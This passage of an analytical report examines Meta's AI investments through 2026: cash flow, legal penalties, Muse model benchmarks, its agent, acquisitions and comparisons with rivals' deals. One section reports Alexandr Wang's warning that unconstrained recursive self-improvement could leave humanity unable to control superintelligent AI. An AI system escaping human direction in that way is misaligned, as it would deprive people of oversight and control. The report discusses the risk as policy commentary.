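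The legal charges had little to do with the fall in free cash flow, which is the cash from Meta's operations minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2025 Meta (2025) still had $10.6 billion of it. The amounts in this table are in billions of dollars:

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 |
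| First, 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third, 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Cash from operations hardly changed during 2026. Free cash flow fell by $14.5 billion between the first and third quarters because capital expenditure rose by $15.1 billion.

Meta will pay the main part of the teen settlement, $12.7 billion, in annual instalments over ten years, according to Rijo (2026), *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*. That is about $1.3 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Another $5.3 billion depends on conditions that may not be met.

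A separate privacy case could have a more immediate effect. On 21 October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay a penalty of $25 billion, with interest of 15%, or $3.75 billion, a year. Meta intends to appeal and has set aside an undisclosed amount. The penalty equals about two months of its capital expenditure, so Meta could afford it, but would probably have to borrow more or build more slowly. A lender assessing whether Meta can keep paying for its data centres has to include the penalty, though it should not count in an investor's assessment of the return on Meta's AI spending.

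### Advertising and the chance to resell

Zuckerberg's main argument is that Meta has uses for more computing power than it can supply. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he told analysts in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). If a company waits until it is certain of demand, competitors may already have reserved the available electricity connections and equipment. This is a good reason to sign some contracts early, but it doesn't establish how many to sign.

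Meta also has a profitable use for the servers that does not depend on superintelligence. Its systems predict which posts will keep people's attention and which advertisements they will act on, and larger models make better predictions. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li credited several improvements to these systems with an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook advertisements and a 15.7% increase in conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want).

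If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, with $90 billion going to servers that last six years and the rest to buildings that last 25, the depreciation would be roughly $17 billion a year. Advertising revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter, or $252 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to rise by about 7% to cover the depreciation. Meta would need more than that to pay for electricity, staff and interest.

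Only growth that Meta would not have had without the new servers counts towards the 7%. Advertising revenue grew by 26% over the previous year, but part of that increase came from having more users and a stronger economy. Another year of similar spending would add a further $17 billion of depreciation. Meta does not publish how much of its computing power goes to advertising and how much to training models or running its AI agent, so outsiders cannot calculate the return on either.

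Zuckerberg says Meta could sell some of its computing capacity if it ends up with too much. In July 2026 he told analysts that Meta was getting many offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He said it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because Meta expected a higher margin from "selling intelligence", such as access to its models and agents for businesses (Fortune, 2026).

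Those offers are the best evidence for Meta's case, since other companies were willing to pay for the same capacity. But they reflect prices in mid-2026, and Meta is signing contracts for the 2030s and 2040s. In July it added about $68 billion of leases that begin in 2027 and 2028 and run for 18 to 20 years. To use a building for that long, Meta would have to fill it with new servers at least three times.

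By then the shortage may be over. Gerut cites an estimate by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that technology companies' spending on infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. All this capacity will be used if demand for AI keeps up. Otherwise, Meta will be trying to sell capacity at the same time as other technology companies, and old chips will lose value fastest.

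Meta would also be a newcomer to that market. Microsoft, Google and Amazon already rent computing power to large numbers of customers, so they can more easily find other uses for spare capacity. 凤凰网 reports that analysts repeatedly asked Zuckerberg in July whether Meta would develop a cloud business, and that he gave no specific plans. Meta has begun selling access to its models, but its apps' non-advertising revenue was only $1 billion that quarter, and most of the growth in that revenue came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. The chance to resell capacity therefore protects Meta against a modest surplus, but it is a weak reason to sign 20-year leases on this scale.

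### How investors reacted

Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2025 after Zuckerberg warned that spending would rise further the next year. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, was less worried, and argued in an article by KPRC (2025) that revenue growth of 26% showed Meta's use of AI in advertising was paying off. That growth supports the spending Meta had already done on advertising systems, but it is weaker evidence for the much larger sums it was about to spend, partly on models and agents that did not yet exist.

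In July 2026 Meta's shares fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading. Earnings per share were about 14% below analysts' forecasts, and AI spending had left little free cash flow, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s AI bill swallows nearly all of its free cash flow* (2026). Investors had several reasons to sell, including the legal charges and a revenue forecast below expectations, so the fall does not reflect only their opinion of the data centres.

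In October Meta's shares rose by more than 5% after hours, even though free cash flow had turned negative. Revenue was higher than analysts had expected, and Meta had released Muse Wonder the week before. Bond investors were more nervous. An indicator of Meta's credit risk reached a new high on 22 October, when the latest commitments became public, according to 界面新闻's *AI支出计划引发担忧，Meta信用风险指标升至新高* (2026). Shareholders and lenders can reasonably disagree about this spending, because shareholders keep any extra profit from the data centres, while lenders receive only the agreed interest and still bear some of the risk that Meta has promised more than it can comfortably pay.

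## What Meta has bought and released since

Meta released the first of its Muse models in April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and its own AI agent in September. It was losing Manus over the same months. It also bought Moltbook, a website for AI agents, and cut about 8,000 jobs.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Some accounts give the date as July, when version 1.1 came out. Unlike the Llama 4 models, Muse Spark could reason through a problem before answering and was not available for outsiders to download.

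The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines its results for each model into a weighted average, the Intelligence Index. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model 52 points, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick scored 18. Muse Spark generated 58 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta gave the firm early access, but the firm ran the tests itself.

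The new model was weaker at the kind of work Meta had bought Manus for. In GDPval-AA, models do realistic office tasks and AI judges compare their results in pairs, which produces an Elo rating. Muse Spark's rating was 1,427 and GPT-5.4's was 1,676, so the judges would prefer GPT-5.4's work about 81% of the time. Meta could have run the Manus agent on its own model in April, but subscribers would probably have noticed the difference.

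Meta released three more versions by September. The second, Muse Spark 1.1, appeared on 9 July, and Meta claimed it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Weiss's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026). But independent results in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.4, which was already available in April, and nine points behind Claude Fable 5.

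Meta also opened a public API with version 1.1, so other companies could build products on its model. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. At those prices an average task in the index cost about $0.26, compared with $0.89 for GPT-5.4. The new version could read a million tokens at once, up from 262,000. It also declined more often when it could not answer a question correctly, and its hallucination rate, the share of such questions to which it gave a wrong answer, fell from 73% to 38%.

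The table shows how far Meta's best new model was behind the highest-scoring model at each release.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Highest score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

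The scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis kept changing the index. The original Muse Spark fell from 52 to 43 when the firm introduced harder tests in June, although the model had not changed. In August the firm began using a better AI model to mark some answers, which raised Muse Spark 1.2 from 54 to 57, the largest increase of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm made the tests harder again two days after Muse Spark 1.3 came out, so Muse Wonder Full's 56 does not mean it was worse than its predecessor.

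The gaps are more informative than the scores, and they show Meta catching up quickly over the summer. Much of the improvement was in agentic work. On the second version of GDPval-AA, Muse Spark's rating rose from 1,144 for the April model to 1,709 for the September one, so judges would prefer the later model's work about 96% of the time. The scale sets human performance at 1,000, but a high rating is not good evidence that a model does better work than people, because the judges are AI models and may favour work that resembles their own. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges, even Claude Fable 5.2 completed fewer than half of the projects to a professional standard.

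Part of the September gain came from a single test. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 47% on τ³-Bench Banking, a test of using software tools in banking tasks, up from 35% for version 1.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The test made up 14% of the index when Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June. If the weight was still the same, the improvement contributed about 1.7 of the four points the model gained:

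12 × 0.14 = 1.68

Meta also had a slightly better version of Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 62 and led every other model on the banking test. In early September only Meta's partners could use it.

### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first model since Llama 4 that anyone could download. It has a standard Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict companies with more than 700 million users as Llama 4's does. With 30 billion parameters, the model is small enough to run on one data centre GPU, or in compressed form on a powerful laptop.

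Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Glimmer 35 points, 22 fewer than Muse Spark 1.2 had at the time. That was a good score for its size, though Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B scored 38. Glimmer was much less suitable for agents. Its rating for office work was 953, below the human baseline and well below Qwen's 1,141. It also had a hallucination rate of 82%.

It has fallen behind similar models. It scores 6 on the current, harder index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*, while the median for downloadable models in its size class is 12.

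Glimmer fits what Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 about being careful with open models, since Meta gave away a small model and kept its best one to itself. Meta may have gone further in opening its models since then, as by November Artificial Analysis was also testing one called Muse Spark Open.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Some accounts date Wonder to the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, because Zuckerberg listed it among that quarter's milestones when Meta (2026) published its results. He called Wonder "our first frontier model". Meta trained both models at Prometheus, its first gigawatt-scale data centre, so they are among the first visible results of its infrastructure spending.

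Developers can use Wonder through Meta's API, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's tool for programmers, can use Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5, and Meta's position looked considerably worse. The new version averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The coding tests include real changes to open-source programs, graded on whether the program's maintainers would accept them. For the first time, most of the index (60%) uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for a company to train its models for the tests.

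Muse Wonder scores 44 on the new index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. That put it behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (58), as well as GPT-6 Astra (57), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (50) and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (46). The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place and widened Muse Wonder's gap to the leader.

The two-point gap in the table was for Wonder Full and the 14-point gap is for the ordinary Wonder, so part of the difference comes from the models. The change in tests probably explains some of it too. GPT-6 Astra, which Wonder Full had beaten by three points on the old index, rose to within a point of first place on the new one. The new index also leaves out the banking test on which Muse Spark 1.3 had improved most.

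Meta had expected people to suspect that its models were better at tests than at other work. Its launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), compares scores on tasks Meta had trained its models for with scores on tasks it had not. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results predicted. This is reasonable evidence that Wonder Full is more broadly capable than Meta's previous model, but Meta chose both sets of tasks and did not include other companies' models. The new index is better evidence of Meta's position among its rivals, and suggests that Meta was closer to the leaders than in 2025 but had not caught up.

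In November Meta added a cheap model, Muse Ember. It scores 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Ember has relatively little factual knowledge. It answered 21% of Artificial Analysis' factual questions correctly, but declining to answer 64% kept its hallucination rate down to 17%.

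Ember is much better at one kind of agentic work. AutomationBench-AA tests models on 657 jobs in simulated versions of business software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each job has a set of objectives, and a model scores nothing for the job if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Ember scored 68.1%, level with both Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra. The jobs cover marketing, sales and customer support, which are close to the uses Zuckerberg had in mind for Manus. Within a year of buying Manus, Meta had a cheap model of its own that was as good as OpenAI's leading one at simulated routine business tasks.

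Ember costs $0.10 per million tokens of new input and $0.004 per million tokens of cached input. With perfect caching, the input for the 50-step task would cost about two cents with Ember, compared with $1.04 at Claude Sonnet's July 2025 prices.

### The Muse agent

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, it can work across several apps, use information about its user, and continue a task in the background after the user stops watching. Keverenge reports that her colleagues at Android Authority found it "surprisingly useful in practice".

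The agent is aimed at different users from those of Manus, which sold subscriptions to people who wanted a report or a website and knew how to ask for one. On the July call with investors, Zuckerberg said that agents had succeeded first in programming because engineers were willing to spend time making them work. He argued that a personal agent had to work without any setup and be simple enough for billions of people. He imagined it working around the clock on its owner's health, finances and relationships.

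A version of Muse Spark presumably ran the agent at launch, since Zuckerberg said Meta was improving the model's agentic abilities to build such products. Version 1.3 had come out six days earlier. In October Meta announced that Muse Wonder would soon take over some of the work, starting with subscribers.

Meta emphasised two abilities of the new model. "Active Memory" is its name for carrying information between conversations and retrieving it when it becomes relevant. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a restaurant in June, the agent should take the allergy into account without a reminder. "Active Focus" means that the model keeps working on a difficult goal, tries another approach when the first fails, and checks with the user before it does anything important. Manus's engineers had tried to solve the same problems with files, to-do lists and a record of failed actions.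 Meta has trained the model to handle more of this itself, but the agent still needs other software to store the memories and operate the apps.

The cost of Muse Wonder helps explain why subscribers get it first. An average task in the Intelligence Index costs $6.95 with Wonder and $0.14 with Ember. If 100 million people each gave the agent one such task a day, it would cost about $254 billion a year with Wonder, roughly as much as Meta earns from advertising. With Ember, it would cost $5 billion. These figures use the prices outsiders pay, which may be well above Meta's own costs, and most errands are easier than the tasks in the index. Even so, Meta could not give everyone unlimited use of Wonder for free. It plans to use Wonder to develop specialised models for all the agent's users. Ember could be one of these, although at release Meta offered it only through its API and Muse Code.

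It is unclear how many people use the agent. In July Zuckerberg said that the Meta AI assistant's daily users had increased by 60% since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, but the assistant is an older product and the agent had not yet been released. More than three billion people use one of Meta's apps every day, so the agent could reach a very large audience. That reach is less impressive because Meta AI has long been in those apps, and people who tap on a free assistant once do not necessarily trust it with their calendar and bank details.

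Meta has a separate agent for companies. The Business AIs it was testing when it bought Manus became Meta Business Agents. By July, more than a million businesses a week were using them to talk to customers or make sales on WhatsApp and Messenger. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, used one to handle a whole booking in a single conversation, from choosing a car to paying for it.

Zuckerberg wanted the business agents to later summarise what customers had been asking for, suggest ways to grow and provide information about competitors. He hoped to eventually offer a service that could help someone start and run a business. Meta might charge for some of this as it does for advertising, with the business paying only when the agent achieves a result.

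### Did Manus contribute?

Some of those plans resemble work that the Manus agent already did, such as researching competitors. It is unclear whether Meta used Manus's staff or technology to build any of its own agents.

The timing is consistent with Manus having contributed to Meta's Muse agent. Manus's engineers were with Meta from January, Meta's staff used the Manus agent for internal projects until June, and the Muse agent appeared three months later. Meta could have learned a lot from watching its employees use the Manus agent for five months, even without copying any code. Meta also had a strong reason not to publicize any contribution after China ordered it to give up Manus.

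But there are good reasons to doubt that the contribution was large. Manus reported to Meta's chief operating officer, while the Muse models came from Wang's division, which Meta says had been rebuilding its technology from scratch since the summer of 2025. Manus had never trained a foundation model, and much of its method was already public. Meta also had other people who knew how to build agents, including Ji Lin, who had worked on OpenAI's Operator. The similarity between Manus and Muse is weak evidence either way, because by 2026 most agents planned tasks, used a browser and worked in the background.

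### Moltbook

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, when it still owned Manus. Moltbook is an internet forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, though people can read it. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, launched it on 28 January and said that he had an AI assistant build it and wrote none of the code. An agent can join only if it has a human owner who confirms the connection by posting on X. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program.

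The forum drew a great deal of attention because the agents seemed to be discussing philosophy, founding religions and complaining about their owners. But journalists found that people had prompted many of the most popular posts, and one journalist posted while posing as an agent. In February security researchers discovered that they could read and change the site's data, which showed that its 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 people. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said before the purchase that he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting".

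Meta did not disclose the price, but it was probably small, since the company's goodwill rose by only $214 million in that quarter.

A Meta spokesperson said that the Moltbook team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs and open up "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Most plausibly, Meta would use Moltbook's work to help agents deal with one another. For a person's agent to book a table with a restaurant's agent, each has to be able to identify whom the other represents, and Moltbook had at least tried to link every agent to an owner. Zuckerberg said in July that people would soon interact with several agents, and that this would make WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging services more important.

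The Muse agent and the business agents, which Meta developed itself, are much closer substitutes for Manus than Moltbook is. They make up for the loss of the product more than the loss of its subscribers, because Meta has had to start again with finding people who will pay for an agent. Meta bought Moltbook seven weeks before the Chinese order, so it could hardly have intended the purchase as a replacement, and Moltbook had neither a general-purpose agent nor paying customers like Manus's.

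### The May 2026 job cuts

In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. It still had just over 75,000 employees at the end of June, including most of the people who were leaving. Without them, it would have had about 67,000. The severance cost $1.2 billion, an average of $150,000 per person.

Meta had been hiring AI specialists over the same year, so it was getting smaller while paying more for the people it most wanted.

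The savings were small compared with Meta's spending on infrastructure. If each of the 8,000 employees cost $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, Meta would save $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of the $135 billion or more it planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The severance cost nearly half of what Meta had reportedly paid for Manus. The cuts could still help to limit the fall in Meta's profits.

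### Wang's warning about superintelligence

In November 2026, after Anthropic's Claude solved a famous mathematical problem, Alexandr Wang warned publicly that superintelligence could leave humanity powerless or extinct. He said that "we should not be okay with a handover of society to AI".

Wang's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps design a better one until people no longer understand or direct the process. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if this were "fully unconstrained", and equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

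The words quoted here are about limiting recursive self-improvement, which is narrower than the immediate ban that some accounts say Meta now supports. The difference matters to Meta because it already uses AI to develop AI. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in July that agents were helping Meta's engineers test changes to the systems that recommend posts. People still decide which changes to keep, so this is far from the process Wang described. But any rule would have to specify how much of such work an AI system may do by itself.

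The warning fits awkwardly with the purpose of the division Wang leads. Zuckerberg opened his 2025 statement on personal superintelligence with signs that Meta's systems were improving themselves, which he presented as good news. In July 2026 he repeated that Meta wanted to distribute superintelligence widely rather than concentrate it in a few institutions. Wide distribution addresses the fear that a company or government will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, but not Wang's fear that nobody will be able to control it, because giving billions of people a copy of a system its makers cannot control does not make it safer.

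The two positions are compatible if personal superintelligence is much more modest than the system Wang fears. An agent that understands leases and insurance claims better than its owner could be very useful without being a thousand times more capable than people at everything. But Zuckerberg has never defined superintelligence, so Meta has not said at what point it would stop making its models more capable.

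Wang's position also suits Meta. Its models were behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a limit on self-improvement would probably slow the leaders most. His argument could still be right, but Meta's interest is a reason to examine the details of any rule it proposes. Someone who sincerely believed the argument could also keep building, reasoning that Meta would achieve little by stopping alone. A better test of Wang's sincerity would be whether Meta accepts limits that also restrict its own research.

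## How the purchases compare with one another and with rivals' deals

In 2025 Meta bought whole companies, took a minority stake in another, hired people away from others and built data centres. The table compares the year's main purchases. Prices marked "reported" come from the press, not Meta.

| Purchase | Date | Price | Share and votes | Mainly bought | What happened to the product | Late 2026 |
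|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49%, no votes | People, above all Wang | Still on sale, but large customers moved work elsewhere | Independent, with Meta's stake unchanged |
| Researchers from rival labs | Mostly summer 2025 | Reported packages of up to $250 million each | None | People | None | Some have left, and Meta does not publish how many remain |
| PlayAI and WaveForms | July and August 2025 | Undisclosed | All | People and voice technology | Meta planned to use PlayAI's work in its own products | Part of Meta |
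| Rivos | Autumn 2025 | More than $2.5 billion (reported) | All | People and chip technology | Meta cancelled the first chip based on its design | A second chip is due at the factory in 2028 |
| Limitless | December 2025 | Undisclosed | All | People | Meta stopped selling the Pendant | The guaranteed year of support is ending |
| Manus | Late December 2025 | $2.5 billion plus a $500 million retention pool (reported) | All | Product and team | Stayed on sale | Independent again, with new investors |
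| Data centres and servers | All year | $72.2 billion | Mostly full ownership | Capacity | In use for advertising and AI | Meta plans to spend at least $135 billion in 2026 |

### How large the purchases were

Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 averaged $198 million a day, so the price of Manus was equal to less than two weeks of it:

$2.5 billion ÷ $198 million = 12.6 days

Manus cost as much as about 10 days of Meta's capital expenditure at the "nearly $2 billion" price that China Money Network gives, or 15 days if the retention pool is added to the $2.5 billion price. Scale cost as much as 72 days.

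Meta paid 5.7 times as much for its share of Scale as for Manus, though it bought less than half of Scale and all of Manus. At the price Meta paid, Scale was worth $29.2 billion, nearly 12 times the price of Manus.

In its annual results, Meta reported spending $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies in 2025, compared with $11 million in 2024. Its stake in Scale AI made up 78% of that. Meta did not itemise the other $4 billion, which may include its share of NFDG, the fund that Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross ran. It spent another $4.2 billion in cash on whole businesses and intangible assets, up from $270 million in 2024. Together these purchases cost $22.6 billion, equal to a little under a third of its capital expenditure.

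According to the same accounts, Meta spent $3.4 billion on acquisitions in the last quarter of 2025. The reported prices of Rivos and Manus add up to at least $5 billion, so Meta can't have paid for both in full, in cash, by the end of December. The $2.17 billion it still owed for acquisitions in March 2026 could have been for either company, and it may also have paid partly in shares.

### What the prices reveal about priorities

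Zuckerberg must have thought that Scale's shares, its data and Wang were together worth at least the $14.3 billion that Meta paid. That was nearly six times the price of Manus, but Meta did not necessarily value Scale nearly six times as highly, because a price also depends on what the sellers could get elsewhere. Scale was already discussing a share sale at a valuation of $25 billion, and Manus was seeking investors at a valuation of about $2 billion.

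Comparing Meta's spending on researchers with its spending on data centres is harder still. Higher spending on data centres does not show that Meta thought they mattered more, because it needed a great many chips to train a leading model, however highly it valued its researchers.

The researchers' pay also appears in the accounts gradually, combined with that of all other employees. Meta's share-based pay rose by $3.7 billion in 2025, more than the price of Manus, but that figure covers the whole company. In January 2026 Meta expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs that year, after infrastructure, partly because 2026 would be the first full year of pay for people hired in 2025.

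The data centres also serve advertising, which further complicates the comparison. Debra Aho Williamson, the analyst who defended Meta's spending in October 2025, told reporters that "advertising is the foundation; AI is the growth engine", according to Newsday. If she is right, Meta would have spent much of the $72.2 billion even without a superintelligence effort.

Changes in spending are better evidence than totals. Capital expenditure rose by 84% in 2025, while spending on companies and private stakes rose about eightyfold, or nearly thirtyfold without Scale. Meta had been building data centres on a large scale for years, but its willingness to buy AI companies was new.

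### Deals by Google, Nvidia and OpenAI

Windsurf made an AI tool for programmers. In July 2025, after OpenAI's $3 billion agreement to buy the company collapsed, Google licensed its technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a small group of his colleagues. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) cites unnamed sources for the price of about $2.4 billion, but Google confirmed the hires and said it was not taking a stake. Three days later another coding startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

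Nvidia made a larger deal of the same kind on 24 December 2025, five days before Manus announced its sale. It licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, and hired Groq's founder, its president and other staff. Groq remained independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service running, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

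Press reports put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report lists $13.0 billion at closing and $4.0 billion payable within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The remaining $3 billion may be pay for the Groq employees who moved to Nvidia, since companies normally record such pay separately.

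OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, in February 2026, and neither side published his pay. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenClaw moved to a foundation that OpenAI supports. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg had approached Steinberger personally but lost him to OpenAI.

Steinberger's reasons show a limit to what Meta could buy at the time. He said he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use" and needed "the very latest models and research" (statement reproduced in Tsai, 2026). Meta had money and computing power to offer, but its first Muse model was two months away. Three weeks after his statement, Meta bought Moltbook, whose agents mostly ran on Steinberger's program.

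### Were Meta's methods unusual?

Paying a startup while hiring its leaders was already common before Meta's deal with Scale AI. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares that deal with similar ones from 2024 between Microsoft and Inflection, Amazon and Adept, and Google and Character.AI.

Regulators were also commonly suspicious of such deals. The US senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia that the Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Nvidia's accounts partly support them. The company recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill. American accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the licence as a business purchase, although competition law applies a different test.

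Meta's stake in Scale was a variation on this method. Google and Nvidia received licences, which let them use a startup's technology but gave them no share of its later profits. Meta received a claim on almost half of Scale's value. It could sell that stake, but is also exposed to the loss of customers that followed Wang's departure. Google did not have that problem with Windsurf because it owned no part of the company Mohan left.

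A licence can also lead to a product quickly. By August 2026, eight months after its licensing deal with Groq, Nvidia had a chip system called Groq 3 LPX in full production. Meta bought the whole of Rivos a few months before that deal and has cancelled the first chip that was to use Rivos's design. But Nvidia had less work left to do, because Groq already had a chip in commercial use before the deal.

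Meta's oldest method is to buy companies, as it did with Manus and the smaller startups. It has bought more than 90 since 2005, mostly for their staff, and Zuckerberg said in 2010 that "we buy companies to get excellent people". Meta continued after China's order, buying Assured Robot Intelligence in May 2026 and the Swedish startup Stilla in September. Stilla's work is for Meta's business agents, so it comes closer than Moltbook to replacing Manus.

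Smith called Meta's purchase of Manus one of the first major cases of a leading American technology company buying a startup founded in China. Licensing Manus's technology might have been safer, since the NDRC used a power to reverse changes of ownership and a licensee has no shares to give back. But China could still have applied its export controls or put pressure on Xiao and Ji.

The prices Meta paid for companies were in line with its rivals'. Google reportedly paid about as much for a licence and a few people from Windsurf as Meta did for all of Manus. Nvidia's $17 billion for Groq was 17% of the cash its operations generated that financial year, based on Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), while Meta's investment in Scale was 12% of the cash Meta's operations generated. The pay Meta offered individuals and the number of researchers it recruited in a few months were much more unusual. OpenAI's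 counteroffers suggest that rivals regarded this as a break with normal practice, even though they soon had to respond in kind.

### Competing explanations of the purchases

Liu and O'Neill (2025), two analysts at the research firm Gartner, think Meta plans to own every layer of AI, from data centres to finished products. In *Meta’s Acquisition of Manus Inflames the AI Agent Stack Battle*, they wrote that buying Manus created "the first credible end-to-end AI agent stack". Meta's purchase of Rivos supports their view, because a company that only wanted a good assistant would have little reason to spend more than $2.5 billion on a chip designer. Zuckerberg's argument in April 2026 for designing infrastructure, model and agent together also supports it.

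Meta's dealings with Nvidia fit this explanation badly. In February 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership under which Meta would deploy millions of Nvidia GPUs. Meta also rents computing power from Google, a direct competitor. The word "first" is also doubtful, because Google already had its own AI chips, data centres, leading models and agents. In December 2025 Meta's supposed stack was missing its middle layer, since Manus ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Liu and O'Neill's description fits what Meta had by late 2026, with its Muse models and agent, better than what it bought in 2025.

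Smith's more modest version is that Meta bought Manus to turn its infrastructure spending into products it could sell. This fits Manus, which had paying customers, but explains much less about Scale, whose data and founder Meta wanted for training models.

*Meta Befriends Scale AI* presents the spending as an attempt to catch up after Llama 4. It notes that Meta employees told Fortune in April 2025 that the company's AI lab was "dying a slow death", and that Joelle Pineau, the head of AI research, stepped down the same month. The best evidence for this explanation is that most of the first eleven recruits had worked on reasoning models, which Meta lacked. The timing also fits, because Meta had spent almost nothing on AI companies in the year before Llama 4.

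Catching up with rivals explains only part of Meta's spending. Even after the gap had narrowed, Meta again raised the lower end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026, nine days after releasing Muse Wonder, as EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026) reports. Each generation of models needs more computing, so a company has to keep spending to stay close to its rivals. That can justify spending more on training, but it doesn't explain leases lasting 20 years. Nor does catching up explain the purchase of Manus, which had never trained a foundation model.

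Zuckerberg came closest to describing the spending as insurance when he warned analysts about underinvesting. On this view, the danger is that AI agents will replace apps as the way people use computers, much as smartphones replaced many uses of the desktop. If people asked another company's agent to find a restaurant or buy shoes, they would see fewer of Meta's ads.

Meta has good reason to fear such a change. It reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and in its results it lists dependence on "mobile operating systems, networks, and standards that we do not control" among the risks to its business. It has paid for this kind of protection before through Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and glasses. The division lost $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, when its revenue was $2.2 billion. The 2025 loss alone was more than Meta paid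 for its share of Scale. The $2.5 billion purchase of Manus, an agent that people already paid for, looks like a cheap precaution by comparison.

The data centres are much harder to explain as a rich company's insurance. Capital expenditure took 62% of the cash from Meta's operations in 2025 and 106% in the third quarter of 2026. By then Meta was planning to raise money by issuing a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Insurance usually costs a small fraction of the value of what it covers, because the loss is unlikely. Spending on this scale makes sense only if Zuckerberg thinks the change is likely and expects Meta to profit from it.
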